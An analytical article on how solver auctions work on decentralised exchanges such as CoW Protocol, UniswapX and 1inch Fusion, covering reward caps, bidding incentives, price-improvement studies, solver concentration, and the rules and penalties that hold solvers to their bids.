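T is the total score of all the winning bids. R is the score the auction would have reached without this solver's bids, counting only bids that passed the filter. M is the score of anything the solver won but failed to settle in time. On Ethereum, the upper cap is 50 per cent of the protocol fees from the trades the solver settled. The lower cap is 1 basis point of the volume of each order it failed to settle, up to $20 per order. (Pairs whose prices move together, such as two dollar tokens, have a cap of a tenth of a basis point.)

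In an auction for the $50,000 order alone, the limit price is $49,950. After a fee of 2 basis points, or $10, solver A can give the seller a surplus of $10, solver B $8 and solver C $5. Their scores are $20, $18 and $15. If all three bid honestly, A wins, T is $20, R is $18 and M is zero. The reward is $2, which is below the upper cap of $5. The seller receives $49,960.

A has no reason to bid less. If it offered a surplus of $9, it would keep $1 from the trade, but its reward would drop by $1. In general, a solver that can deliver S and bids s earns (S − s) + (s − R), which equals S − R for any winning bid. Underbidding therefore gains A nothing and risks losing to B. Solvers have the same incentives as in a second-price auction, but the seller gets A's full bid instead of B's.

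But the seller has paid for this through the fee. In a second-price auction with no fee, the same three solvers would have given the seller a surplus of $18. On CoW, the seller gets $10 and A gets $2. Of the other $8, $3 goes into a weekly pool for solvers and $5 stays with the protocol, which spends part of its revenue rewarding accurate price quotes.

Each solver's share of CoW's weekly pool depends mainly on the surplus it offered, including on orders it lost, multiplied by its rate of successful settlement. This rewards a losing solver for making a serious bid. On this order, B would get 35 per cent of the weight and C 22 per cent if all three solvers were equally reliable.

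### When the leader is far ahead

Suppose A finds a much better route and can offer a surplus of $30, while B can still offer only $8. A would receive $22 under the formula, but the cap limits this to $5.

| Surplus A bids | Seller's surplus | A keeps from the trade | A's reward | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $30 | $0 | $5 | $5 |
| $20 | $20 | $10 | $5 | $15 |
| $13 | $13 | $17 | $5 | $22 |
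| $9 | $9 | $21 | $1 | $22 |
| $7 | $8 (B wins) | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Of the bids that would win, an honest one is now the worst for A. A does best by bidding between $8 and $13, and the seller loses at least $17 of the $30. A has to guess what B will bid, as it would in a first-price auction. If the cap were zero, this would be an ordinary first-price auction.

The cap matters more if it binds often. *Combinatorial Auctions* reports that it bound in about 9 per cent of auctions, and the replay of early 2025 auctions found 8 per cent. Both figures come from a period when CoW's cap was fixed, at about 0.012 ether on Ethereum according to *CIP-74*, the proposal that replaced it in December 2025. At $2,500 per ether, that was $30 for an order of any size. The volume fee now gives a cap of 1 basis point, which is $1.37 on CoW's average trade of $13,700. The cap only reaches $30 on orders of $300,000.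 It therefore probably binds on ordinary orders much more often than before, though solvers may compete more closely on small orders.

CoW can't simply remove the cap, because it would then have to pay A $22 out of a $10 fee.

### Bids that fail to settle

If A wins with its original $10 bid but doesn't settle in time, M is $20 and the formula gives −$18. The lower cap reduces this to a $5 payment by A. The forum post *How penalties affect bidding of solvers* shows how the risk of this penalty lowers honest bids. A solver that settles with probability p, can offer a score of S and faces a penalty cap of c should bid the larger of

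p × S and S − c × (1 − p) ÷ p.

If A has a 90 per cent chance of success, it should bid $19.44 instead of $20, which costs the seller 56 cents. A 90 per cent chance is realistic, since a solver called Wraxyn said it had failed to settle 568 of 5,000 winning batches, or about 11 per cent. In 63 of these cases, the solution was sound but CoW's standard submission software sent it late.

Removing the penalty would save the seller 56 cents but encourage solvers to make bids they probably can't honour. For example, a solver might be able to offer a surplus of $10 now, with a 10 per cent chance that prices will shift before the deadline and let it offer $60. Without a penalty, it could bid $60, win, and abandon the trade nine times out of ten. The post suggests that solvers already overbid regularly and pay the resulting penalties out of their rewards.

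Once a solver settles, the seller should get exactly what the solver bid. If the market has moved against the solver since bidding, the solver can draw on tokens held in the settlement contract, and CoW bills it each week for the net shortfall. CoW can also confiscate part of a solver's bond if the solver systematically breaks the rules.

### Fees on better prices

The worked example includes only the volume fee. For a market order, CoW shows the user a quote and sets the limit price at that quote minus a slippage tolerance. If the trade beats the quote, the protocol takes half of the improvement, according to CoW Protocol's *Fees*. On a limit order that the market can't fill when the user places it, the protocol takes half the surplus. When competition among solvers improves the price, these users therefore get only about half of each extra dollar.

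The wallet or website that submits the order, called the partner, can add its own fee. In CoW's worked example, a user sells one ether for a quoted 10,000 dollar tokens, and the best execution would deliver 10,010. The protocol takes 7 and the partner, charging 1 per cent, takes 100. At that rate, the partner fee on the $50,000 order would be about $500, far more than the differences between solvers in these examples.

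### UniswapX: quotes first, then a falling price

UniswapX gives one solver the first chance to fill each order. According to Uniswap's *Auction Types*, Uniswap Labs asks an approved group of solvers, called quoters, for prices and compares the best one with the price from Uniswap's own pools. If the quoter's price is better, the user sees it and signs an order with a minimum payout. Uniswap Labs then asks the quoters for a final quote. The highest bidder gets the exclusive right to fill the order for about 24 seconds on Ethereum and 2 to 4 seconds on other blockchains.

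If the winner backs out, the order opens to everyone. The price starts at or slightly below the abandoned quote and falls towards the user's minimum for about a minute, and then the order expires. On some orders, an outsider can also fill the order during the exclusive period by paying the user a set amount more than the winner would.

The final quotes work much like bids in a sealed first-price auction, so solvers have a reason to offer less than they could. The winner can also back out if the market moves against it, as in the $60 example above. Uniswap doesn't charge a fee for backing out, but it can ignore quotes from solvers who do so too often.

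Uniswap has been moving away from auctions that are open from the start. Uniswap (2026) announced in June that it would switch to exclusive quotes on Base and Arbitrum, two blockchains where anyone could previously compete for an order immediately. Anyone outside the approved group now mostly gets orders that the winning quoter declined.

### 1inch Fusion: a falling price from the start

1inch Fusion uses a Dutch auction for every order. Several solvers, which 1inch calls resolvers, can each fill part of a large order. 1inch recommends that resolvers divide orders into six to ten parts and check whether any part is profitable to fill. A resolver that can only offer a good price on $5,000 can therefore improve the result of a $50,000 order. The auction's price curve also adjusts to gas fees, the blockchain charges that the resolver pays.

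The starting rate matters as much as the number of resolvers. Suppose A can deliver $20 above the limit and B $18, before any venue fee. If the curve starts at $25, A can profit once it falls below $20, but B may take the order if A waits until it falls below $18. The seller gets between $18 and $20. If the curve starts at $12, both can fill the order immediately at a profit. They then compete on speed, and the seller gets at most $12, however many resolvers there are. Under 1inch's *Terms of Use for Resolvers* (2026), 1inch's quoting service prepares the curve, so the user relies on 1inch to estimate the market well.

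The same terms cover tools that let AI software fill orders. 1inch doesn't review the agent's prompts, logic or trading decisions, and the resolver bears the risk. Agent-solvers can therefore already take part if their operators pass 1inch's identity checks.

| | CoW Protocol | UniswapX | 1inch Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| How solvers compete | Sealed bids on single orders and groups | Approved quoters bid, then the price falls for anyone | The price falls until resolvers accept |
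| What the user gets | The winning bid | The winning quote, or a point on the falling curve | The curve's rate when each part is filled |
| What the winner earns | A capped reward, plus anything it held back | What it held back | What it held back |

### Do users get better prices?

Yuminaga, Chen and Sui (2025), in *Execution Welfare Across Solver-based DEXes*, compared trades on all three venues with what a single Uniswap pool would have paid. Their measure, execution welfare, is

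(solver's payout − pool's payout after gas) ÷ pool's payout after gas.

They used trades from 26 August 2023 to 5 February 2024 in two pairs: ether against the dollar token USDC, which is among the most heavily traded pairs, and ether against PEPE, a joke token. For each trade, they simulated the same swap in the largest pool on Uniswap version 2 (V2) and the largest on version 3 (V3), as the pools stood at the start of the block.

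For ether against USDC, solvers consistently beat the V2 pool, by 100 basis points or more on trades above 100 ether. Against the V3 pool, where liquidity is more concentrated around the current price, the typical gain was close to zero or slightly negative, and only CoW consistently did better. On the largest trades, CoW's advantage over V3 exceeded 20 basis points, while 1inch Fusion's was 5 to 10 and UniswapX's 0 to 10. Small trades often did worse than the pool, especially those under 1 ether on 1inch Fusion.

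The pattern reversed for PEPE, mainly because the V2 pool held $10 million and the V3 pool only $2 million to $5 million. Solvers barely improved on V2 overall but clearly beat V3, and CoW's smallest trades beat it by more than 500 basis points.

This reversal shows how much the result depends on the choice of pool. The V2 pool charges a fee of 30 basis points, so a solver can beat it just by using a cheaper pool. But traders rarely have to choose a single pool, because routing software splits their orders across several. A comparison with one pool therefore can't separate the value of competing solvers from the value of ordinary routing.

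Yuminaga and colleagues acknowledge this and several other limits. They have no data on orders that no solver filled, so the results would look too good if solvers pick the profitable orders. They also can't measure how long users waited, and a late fill in a falling market costs the seller money. CoW was giving solvers 16 million of its own tokens a year, and 1inch was giving them 10 million of its own, so part of any improvement may have come from subsidies.

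*Quantifying Price Improvement in Order Flow Auctions* (Bachu, Wan and Moallemi, 2024) uses a better benchmark. It simulates about 16,000 swaps between ether and USDC from November and December 2023 through Uniswap's ordinary router, which searches all of Uniswap's pools. The comparison covers all trades from each website, including those that didn't go to solvers, because the websites choose which orders to send to solvers and those orders may be easier to improve. Uniswap's users did 4.6 basis points better than the benchmark and 1inch's users 4.3, or $23 and $21.50 on a $50,000 order. Most of the gain came from access to more liquidity. For orders below $25,000, the results were too noisy to show a reliable improvement.

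Bachu and colleagues ignored the fees that the websites charged and left out CoW, because its batches need a different method. Bachu and Wan also worked for Uniswap Labs. Even so, 4 to 5 basis points is a more believable estimate of what solvers add on this pair than the gains over a V2 pool, since ordinary routing was the realistic alternative.

Newer evidence suggests that ordinary routing on this pair leaves little to improve. *Quantifying Sub-Optimality in Routing for Automated Market Makers* (Xi and Moallemi, 2026) compared 2.98 million swaps with the best routes across multiple pools. The average shortfall was 2.02 basis points, or about $10 on a $50,000 order, which almost exactly equals CoW's volume fee. A solver that only finds the best route through public pools would therefore save the average trader roughly as much as the fee costs. To leave the user clearly better off on this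 pair, it would need something the pools don't have, such as its own inventory or another user to match with.

CoW introduced the volume fee in December 2025, after the trades in both solver studies. In *Incentives and Market Structure in Intent-Based Exchanges*, Zhang (2026) tested whether CoW's prices changed after the reform that introduced the fee. Zhang discarded a simple comparison with UniswapX, which suggested that prices had worsened by 25 basis points, because the two venues had already been moving differently before the reform. A second method, which compared CoW with a series built to match its earlier behaviour, showed an improvement of 2.8 basis points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

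Zhang concludes that any change in average prices was smaller than about 7 basis points and not economically meaningful. The second claim is too strong, because 7 basis points is $35 on the $50,000 order, more than the entire gain that Bachu and colleagues attributed to solvers. The reform could have eliminated a gain of that size without showing up in the data. Zhang also didn't test whether users would have done better elsewhere. That would require comparing the current auctions with multi-pool routing, after all fees, which none of these studies does.

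## Why a few solvers win most of the trade

About 22 solvers were active on CoW Protocol on a typical day in early 2026, but one of them won roughly 40 per cent of the trade by value. Several other venues are more concentrated. The figures in the table come from Zhang for CoW and UniswapX, Yuminaga and colleagues for 1inch Fusion, and *Exploiting Liquidity Exhaustion Attacks in Intent-Based Cross-Chain Bridges* (2026) for two bridges, where solvers move users' tokens from one blockchain to another.

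| Venue | Period | Largest solvers | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoW Protocol | December 2025 to March 2026 | One has 39.5% of value | 0.241 |
| UniswapX | December 2025 to March 2026 | not given | 0.522 |
| 1inch Fusion | August 2023 to February 2025 | Three have 80% of value | not given |
| Across (bridge) | published February 2026 | One has 24% of orders | not given |
| deBridge (bridge) | published February 2026 | One has 94% of orders | not given |

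An index of 0.522 corresponds to about two firms of equal size, and 0.241 to about four. In the period to February 2025, two trading firms, SCP and Wintermute, handled over 90 per cent of UniswapX's volume. Wintermute was also the largest solver on CoW, with 25 per cent. UniswapX attracted far more solvers at first. Chitra and colleagues counted over 2,000 addresses that had filled orders there since its 2023 launch, but only 12 in January 2024. All these figures count addresses or solver names, so the number of independent firms could be lower.

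### What it costs to compete

A new solver first needs permission. On CoW, four of fifteen keyholders must sign to add a solver to the approved list, according to a 2026 filing by CoW Protocol. The solver also needs a bond. UniswapX and 1inch also choose who can take part.

A solver then needs software that finds good routes. This is hard enough to write that in 2025 Barter, one of CoW's largest solvers, bought the code of a competitor called Copium. Barter told Blockworks that its own strength was routing orders through public pools, while Copium's was getting quotes from market makers. DL News reported that the deal included Copium's routing code and testing tools but none of its staff.

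The third cost is inventory. A solver that routes through pools needs little capital, because it can use the seller's tokens in the trade, but one that fills orders from its own stock has to finance that stock and bear the risk that its price falls. Yuminaga and colleagues found that over 85 per cent of trades on CoW went through pools, while over 85 per cent of UniswapX's volume came from market makers' inventory. The need for inventory may be one reason UniswapX is more concentrated than CoW.

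Large orders may do more than slow refunds to concentrate trade among a few solvers on bridges. A solver pays the user on one blockchain and waits for a refund, with a median wait of about 1,000 seconds on deBridge and more than two hours on Across. A solver that fills $1 million of orders an hour would therefore have about $280,000 tied up on deBridge and over $2 million on Across. The wait can't be the main explanation, because deBridge is much more concentrated than Across despite its faster refunds. Orders on deBridge are also significantly larger.

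### Deciding whether to enter

Chitra and colleagues model competition between solvers in two steps, entry and then search. First, n potential solvers decide whether to enter an auction. Each knows its own entry cost, but not what price it will find or how many rivals it will face. It enters if its expected profit exceeds its cost.

With k rivals, the expected profit is

S(k) = ∫ F(x)^k × (1 − F(x)) dx,

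where F is the distribution of prices that solvers can deliver, and the integral starts at the price the user could get anyway.

For example, suppose the improvement a solver can find over that price averages $100 and follows an exponential distribution, so small improvements are common and large ones increasingly rare. A solver with k rivals has a 1 in k + 1 chance of finding the best improvement. The gap between the best and the runner-up averages $100 however many solvers compete, so each solver's expected profit is $100 ÷ (k + 1). If improvements are instead spread evenly between $0 and $100, the gap narrows as solvers join, and profits fall much faster.

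| Rivals | Expected profit, exponential | Expected profit, evenly spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100.00 | $50.00 |
| 1 | $50.00 | $16.67 |
| 4 | $20.00 | $3.33 |
| 9 | $10.00 | $0.91 |

In equilibrium, solvers enter if their cost is below a threshold c, at which a solver just breaks even:

sum over k of [chance that k rivals enter] × S(k) = c.

A higher threshold means more rivals and lower profits, so only one value of c satisfies the equation. If there are 100 potential solvers with entry costs spread evenly between $0 and $100, the threshold is about $10 in the exponential case, and about ten solvers enter. In the evenly spread case, it is about $4.50, and four or five enter. For large n, the number of entrants grows with the square root of n in the exponential case and with the cube root in the evenly spread case. In the exponential case, going from 100 to 400 potential solvers would therefore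 only double the number of entrants, from about ten to about twenty.

A market with few entrants may still be working properly. S(k) also equals the amount by which one more solver raises the expected best price, so entry stops roughly where another solver would cost more than it adds. Users would still prefer more solvers, since they gain from closer competition and don't pay the entry costs directly.

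The model describes a single auction, but a real solver spreads its costs over many. If one entry cost covered ten similar auctions, the same algebra would give about three times as many entrants in the exponential case. A venue that attracts more orders should therefore attract more solvers, though not in proportion.

Every solver enters if prices follow a Pareto distribution with an infinite mean, because the chance of a huge profit justifies any cost. Chitra and colleagues simulate this case and find that, as the number of solvers grows, the user's average payout becomes a tiny fraction of the best solver's average price. But a few extreme draws dominate that average price. In a typical auction under their settings, the runner-up can deliver nearly half of what the best solver can, however many solvers compete. The case also seems unlike trading ether against dollars, where nobody can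 expect to find a price many times better than the public one.

### When fewer solvers help the user

In the second step, the k solvers that entered choose how hard to search. An effort of e works like drawing e prices at random between 0 and 1 and keeping the best, where 1 is the greatest possible gain. This effort costs α(k) × e² ÷ 2. The term α(k) represents congestion, and it rises with k if solvers get in one another's way, for instance by trying to buy the same scarce token.

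Each solver searches until a little more effort would cost as much as it is expected to earn. This gives

α(k) × e × (1 + ke)² = 1.

Each solver searches less as k grows, because it is less likely to win. The user's expected payout is

[(k − 1)e ÷ (1 + (k − 1)e)] × [ke ÷ (1 + ke)].

The table solves both equations for three kinds of congestion, with the greatest possible gain set to $100 and payouts rounded to ten cents.

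| Solvers | No congestion (α = 1) | Proportional (α = k) | Steep (α = k²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $10.60 | $6.00 | $3.00 |
| 5 | $24.90 | $8.60 | $1.40 |
| 10 | $35.30 | $9.40 | $0.60 |

With steep congestion, the user does best with two solvers, and a planner who cares only about users would keep the others out. With proportional congestion or none, every additional solver helps. A single solver always leaves the user with nothing, so some competition helps even when congestion grows faster than proportionally. If α = k^1.2, for example, the user's payout rises until about five solvers have entered. Chitra and colleagues' claim that restricting entry always helps under such congestion is therefore slightly too strong.

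The case for restricting entry therefore depends on steep congestion. That is plausible for an obscure token that every solver has to get from the same few holders, but much less so for ether. Chitra and colleagues didn't measure congestion, and they leave open whether solvers face it in practice.

They also assume that the solvers who enter will compete. With steep congestion, cutting the number of solvers from five to two raises the user's payout from $1.40 to $3.00, but if those two then collude, the payout could fall to zero. A venue that restricts entry to benefit users would have to be fairly confident that the remaining solvers won't collude.

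### What happened when CoW changed its rewards

Zhang's July 2026 study uses CoW's reward reform of 8 December 2025 as a natural experiment. The reform replaced the fixed cap of about $30 on a winning solver's reward with a cap equal to the protocol fees on the winner's trades. (CoW later halved the new cap.) If only the volume fee of 2 basis points is counted, the new cap was lower than the old one for orders under $150,000 and higher for larger orders. The reform made being the best solver more profitable for very large orders and less profitable for small ones.

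Zhang tracked solvers' daily shares of trading value for 395 days, ending on 30 March 2026. After the reform, the Herfindahl index rose from 0.176 to 0.241, equivalent to a fall from 5.7 equally sized solvers to 4.1. The largest solver's share rose from 29.6 to 39.5 per cent. The number of active solvers barely changed, so the rise in concentration came from shares shifting between solvers.

The timing fits the reform well, since the sharpest break in the index came four days after it, on 12 December. UniswapX also became more concentrated that month without changing its rules, but its break came on 31 December, and a different solver drove it.

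One solver, Rizzolver, accounts for most of the overall increase on CoW. If Zhang leaves it out, the index's jump at the reform shrinks from 0.055 to 0.004. Zhang therefore puts more weight on how the change varied with order size:

| Order size | Change in index | Change without Rizzolver |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | −0.086 | −0.085 |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | −0.052 | −0.055 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | +0.025 | 0.000 |
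| Over $100,000 | +0.085 | +0.036 |

Concentration fell for small orders and rose for large ones, with or without Rizzolver. Four groups can be ranked in 24 ways, so this exact ranking would occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time. That is the strongest result this test can give with four groups, but it is only moderate evidence.

The reason for this pattern is less clear. Zhang's explanation is that solvers with large inventories can fill large orders more cheaply, so higher rewards on those orders favoured them. But the study doesn't measure inventories. Its formal model also gives the same reward to whichever solver wins, which can't change who wins, by the same argument Zhang uses to show that the fee is neutral. The reward could only matter by changing which solvers invest in large orders or bid on them. This seems likely enough, but the model leaves it out.

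The mix of orders may also have changed. CoW Protocol's *CIP-74 Retrospective* reports that volume fell by more than expected in the six weeks after the reform. In Zhang's data, the top solver's large trades fell from 191 a day to about 100 even though its share of large trades rose, so large orders must have become much rarer. The orders that disappeared may have been those the top solver's rivals used to win.

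A second rule change allowed a test of this explanation. On 3 February 2026, CoW cut the volume fee from 2 to 0.3 basis points on pairs whose prices move together, which also shrank the rewards. If rewards cause concentration, large orders in those pairs should then have become less concentrated. Zhang estimates that their concentration index fell by 0.042 relative to other orders, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 0.092 to a rise of 0.008. Because the test could reliably detect only changes of 0.072 or more, the result gives the explanation little support but doesn't count against it.

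Zhang found no change in average prices and ruled out any above about 7 basis points. But the test pools trades of all sizes, so slightly worse prices for large orders could have been offset by slightly better prices for small ones.

### Who pays for the second-best solver?

Concentration for small orders may have fallen partly because the strongest solvers lost interest in them, so the fall isn't necessarily good news for the people who place them. CoW Protocol's *CIP-85*, a proposal from March 2026, describes small orders as barely profitable or unprofitable since the reform, which could push solvers towards large orders and niches.

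The proposal also points out that a solver earns nothing for coming second. This is a problem for users because the runner-up often determines how good a price they get. On the $50,000 order in the first section, solver B earned nothing in an open auction, even though its presence raised the seller's payout from $49,700 to $49,900.

CoW's remedy was the weekly pool that pays solvers for serious bids, including losing ones. An early version counted the orders each solver bid on. CoW estimated that under this version, the solver that settled the most small trades would have earned 25.3 ether over twelve weeks, compared with the 3.3 ether it had earned from those trades.

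Some solvers objected. In the forum thread *Second price auction is broken for small orders since CIP-74*, one asked why an advanced solver should share its profit with others that submit poor bids they may not even be able to execute. CoW's team conceded that solvers could game such payments, and suggested paying only the best few bidders on each order, who run a real risk of winning. The team also argued that reliable backup is worth paying for, since solvers otherwise have little reason to support trades that are useful to the venue but hard to profit from. Token holders approved the proposal on 6 April 2026, according to DefiLlama's *CoW DAO*. Zhang's data end a week earlier, so it is unknown whether the new payments have reduced concentration.

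### Concentration without collusion, and the reverse

When a few solvers win most of the trade, fewer firms would have to agree to collude, each would get a larger share of the gain, and it would be easier to tell who broke the agreement. Large solvers may also compete with each other on several venues, as Wintermute's position on both CoW and UniswapX suggests, so a firm that undercuts the others on one venue could face a price war on all of them. But neither Zhang nor Yuminaga and colleagues tested for collusion.

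Market shares can even look more competitive when the seller gets a worse price. Suppose solvers A, B and C repeat the $50,000 auction from the first section many times, and what each can deliver never changes. If they bid honestly in an open auction, A wins every time. The Herfindahl index of concentration is 1, the highest possible, and the seller gets $49,900. If A and B instead take turns staying out, each wins half the auctions. The index drops to 0.5, but the seller gets only $49,700.

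Users can get good prices from two strong rivals, and ten more solvers as weak as C would add nothing in this example. There is some evidence of good prices in concentrated markets. Bachu and colleagues found that Uniswap's users did 4.6 basis points better than with ordinary routing in late 2023. A few weeks later, three firms were filling about 79 per cent of UniswapX's volume.

*Independent look at ENS Endowment execution quality* found that the fund behind the Ethereum Name Service traded about $39 million on CoW over 90 days in orders of at least $250,000. The average cost was 0.53 basis points against the public mid-price, or about $13 on a $250,000 order. These orders are in the size range where Zhang found the largest rise in concentration. However, the fund is a single, sophisticated customer trading in deep markets, so people selling obscure tokens may do much worse.

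To tell a dominant solver from a bidding ring, an investigator would need to know what the losing solvers bid and what they could have delivered.

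## Rules, bonds and penalties that hold solvers to their bids

CoW Protocol's rules apply to each trade separately and don't depend on knowing what the losing solvers could have delivered. They are enforced in three layers. A program on the ledger rejects some trades, the auction software checks bids and settlements, and the token holders of CoW DAO can punish violations that get past both. CoW DAO's *CoW Protocol Documentation* lists the rules for each layer.

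### Three layers of enforcement

The settlement contract rejects any trade that pays the user less than the limit price, and any settlement from an address that isn't on the list of approved solvers. Both checks run before the trade completes, so nobody has to watch for violations.

The auction software discards any bid that gives different prices to orders on the same directed pair, and it applies the fairness filter to group bids. After a trade settles, the software compares the result with the winning bid. The solver, the score and the amounts must match, and the trade must have met the deadline, which is three blocks (about 36 seconds) on Ethereum. If the trade fails this check, CoW can immediately remove the solver from the approved list until someone has inspected the case. The check would catch solver A's $300 short delivery in the first section, which the contract accepts.

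The third layer covers rules that no program enforces in advance. Most of them date from 2022, when *CIP-11* (marco, harisang and colleagues) proposed them as a "social consensus". A CIP is a CoW improvement proposal, which token holders vote on. CoW's core team runs monitoring tools over every settlement and flags suspicious ones. Token holders can then vote to slash the solver's bond, which means confiscating some of the money behind it.

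| Abuse | Layer | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Paying less than the limit price | Contract | The trade fails |
| Delivering less than the bid | Auction software | CoW can suspend the solver |
| Shifting surplus between orders | Auction software in part, then governance | The filter rejects some bids; otherwise refund or slashing |
| Paying less than public pools would | Governance | Refund, then slashing |
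| Inflating a score | Governance | Possible slashing |
| Bidding above what one can deliver | Governance, plus a small automatic penalty for failing to settle | Possible slashing if systematic |
| Misusing shared funds | Weekly accounts, then governance | A bill, or slashing |

A solver could inflate its score by inventing a token and trading it with itself at a large paper surplus. A subtler method is to overbid, promising more than its route can deliver and hoping that its reward or a lucky price movement will cover the difference. If the trade settles, the user gets the promised amount, so the immediate harm is to honest rivals and the reward budget.

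The shared funds are fees that collect in the settlement contract. Solvers can draw on these fees if they settle up each week. Under CoW DAO's *Solver competition accounting process*, a solver that ends a week owing money gets no payout for that week. But netting gains against losses over a week still lets solvers overbid somewhat. A participant in the *CIP-11* discussion had seen solvers get lucky early in the week and then deliberately run small losses to win more orders.

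None of these rules makes a price quote binding. *CIP-72* (harisang, felixhenneke and hchone, 2025) reported that many solvers had for months quoted optimistic prices when users placed orders, then bid less in the auction. CoW now pays for quotes according to how close they come to the executed price.

### The reference-price test

The EBBO rule, short for "Ethereum's best bid and offer", requires solvers to pay users at least as much as public pools would. The name comes from the national best bid and offer, the public quote that protects customers of American stockbrokers.

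The test counts only certain pools, which on Ethereum are those of Uniswap versions 2 and 3, Sushiswap, Swapr, Balancer version 2 and PancakeSwap. A route can go straight from the token sold to the token bought, or pass through one of eight base tokens, which include ether and the main dollar tokens. The test excludes private dealers and other exchanges such as Curve, although solvers use both.

*Towards formalizing EBBO rules* gives an example in which a user sells 100 ether for COW, the protocol's own token. One pool holds 100 ether and a million COW. A second holds 100 ether and 1,000 GNO (a base token), and a third holds 1,000 GNO and a million COW. Ignoring fees, the possible payouts are:

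| Route | COW received |
|---|---|
| All through the direct pool | 500,000 |
| All through GNO | 333,000 |
| Two thirds direct, one third through GNO | 600,000 |

The reference is 600,000 COW because the test allows split orders. A solver that used only the direct pool would owe the user 100,000 COW.

Chris, Angelidakis and Henneke (2024), in *CIP-52*, set out the procedure, which token holders approved in November 2024:

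1. The core team chooses a block between the start of the auction and the settlement, and computes the best permitted route at that block. The shortfall is the amount by which this route beats what the user received.
2. The team asks the solver to pay the user the shortfall within 72 hours.
3. The solver can challenge the result by naming a different block. The team may then recompute the shortfall there, and the solver can't challenge it again.
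4. If the solver pays, the case closes. If it doesn't, the team suspends it and publishes the calculation. After another 72 hours, token holders vote on taking the amount from the bond and paying the user. If they vote no, the solver is reinstated.

Users and rival solvers can also report violations, but only within three months of the trade. There is no minimum amount, because a minimum would let solvers aim to stay just below it.

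The choice of block matters because a route that was best when the solver bid may no longer be best at settlement. Under the earlier forum proposal, a solver would have broken the rule only if the reference route was better at every block between bid and settlement. The adopted rule instead gives the solver one challenge, which is weaker protection.

The discussion of the forum proposal gives a practical reason not to reject bad prices before the trade, though that would be simpler. An auction then contained 2,000 to 3,000 open orders, too many to price in the time available. One solver also objected to having to withhold bids that could win. It argued that if the reference price matters that much, the auction should use it to select winners.

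The test matters most when few solvers compete for an order or when a solver combines several orders, because most violations occur in those cases, according to the forum proposal.

### The GlueX incident

On 7 November 2024, a solver called GlueX lost $76,783 of CoW's shared funds. According to *CIP-55* (Chris and Angelidakis, 2024), GlueX had deployed a new program to carry out its winning bids and given it permission to move seven kinds of token out of the settlement contract. A bug let anyone use this permission. MEV bots took the money in 67 transactions, most of it within five minutes.

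CoW's alerts worked well, and the team acknowledged the problem within a minute. It took 38 minutes to remove GlueX from the approved list and revoke the permissions. GlueX admitted the mistake, repaid everything the next day and later returned to the auction. No user lost money because the contract held only fees.

The vote to slash the bond came three weeks later and passed with almost no opposition. It only moved money from the bonding pool to CoW, and GlueX had already repaid that money. Chris and Angelidakis suggested that future charges exceed the damage, to cover the work and stress, but they proposed no extra penalty for an accident.

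*CIP-22* (Anna, 2023) describes an earlier case that followed the same course. The solver Barter, 11 days after its approval, lost $166,183 through a similar permission. Barter had noticed the flaw and replaced the program but forgot to cancel the old permission. It repaid the money within hours. In both cases, the bond system recovered losses from carelessness, so neither tests how well it deters a solver that means to steal.

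### Surplus shifted to CoW's own pools

Early in 2025, one solver repeatedly moved surplus from users' orders to CoW AMMs, liquidity pools that CoW designed. A bid's score counted both the pools' trades and users' orders, so moving surplus between them didn't lower the solver's chance of winning.

In the best-known trade, the user sold ether for cbBTC, a token backed by bitcoin, and received 29.6442 cbBTC. *Recent surplus shifting issues involving CoW AMMs*, a post on CoW's forum, compares this with two alternatives:

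| Execution | cbBTC received |
|---|---|
| A good route through Uniswap | 29.67 |
| What the user received | 29.6442 |
| The EBBO reference route | 25.97 |

The trade passed the EBBO test easily because the reference was 12.5 per cent worse than what Uniswap offered. The post explains that the Uniswap route was more complex than the test allows. The only intermediate token it names, WBTC, is a base token, so one of the route's two steps presumably contained further steps.

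The team therefore relied on the separate rule against shifting surplus. Using the Uniswap route as the benchmark, it concluded that the user was owed at least 0.026 cbBTC, then worth about 0.86 ether. This is a low estimate, since the pool gained much more. In several other cases, the solver refunded the entire amount it had shifted.

Monitoring had flagged some of these trades, but the team was busy and didn't follow up in time. The team began a systematic review on 24 March 2025, several days before the issue became public, and worked backwards through the flagged trades. CoW adopted the fairness filter that May, so the auction software took over part of a problem that had been left to governance. The filter only helps if some solver makes a good single bid for the user's order.

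### A $50 million order that broke no rule

On 12 March 2026, a user swapped $50.4 million for tokens worth about $36,000 through CoW's widget on the lending site Aave. According to The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems* (2026), the trade respected the limit price. But CoW had set that limit from a terrible quote, after an outdated cap on computation made its software reject quotes of $5 million to $6 million. The user had also ticked a box accepting a possible total loss.

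One solver in CoW's auctions found a better route and won twice in a row, but never submitted either trade. It then stopped bidding, and a much worse bid won. CoW admitted that its auction had "no mechanism to detect or escalate this pattern". It now reduces the weekly rewards of solvers that repeatedly win without settling, but the direct penalty is at most $20 per order.

The EBBO test probably wouldn't have helped. The user was swapping Aave deposit receipts, which a solver has to convert into ordinary tokens first. *Towards formalizing EBBO rules* had warned that the test would miss bad prices on tokens that need such extra steps.

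### When does cheating pay?

Suppose a solver gains G by cheating, CoW catches it with probability q, and it then loses P in total, including anything it pays back. Cheating doesn't pay if

G < q × P.

A penalty deters a solver that cares only about money if q × P > G, where q is the chance of being caught, P is the penalty and G is the gain from cheating. If the solver only has to return what it took, P equals G. The condition then can't be met, because q can't exceed 1, and the solver can expect to keep (1 − q) × G. If P is k times G, cheating loses money on average when k is greater than 1 ÷ q. Participants in the *CIP-11* discussion made this point when they argued for a fine of k times the amount stolen. One suggested a fine of twice the amount, which would be enough only if CoW caught more than half of all violations.

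The table compares a theft of shared funds with a long series of small shortfalls, using invented probabilities.

| | One large theft | Many small shortfalls |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | $200,000 | $5 on each of 10,000 orders |
| Chance of detection | 95% | 2% per order |
| Total penalty needed | $210,526 | $250 per order |
| Penalty as a multiple of the gain | 1.05 | 50 |
| Expected profit if the solver only repays | $10,000 | $49,000 |

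The large theft takes four times as much money but is far easier to deter, because it shows up on the ledger within minutes and the thief would also lose its place in the auction.

*CIP-52* is badly suited to the small shortfalls, because it requires the solver to refund only the shortfall and closes the case once the solver pays. The solver's cost is even lower if the trade earned a back-run refund through MEV Blocker, because CoW uses that refund to reimburse the solver for some or all of what it paid the user.

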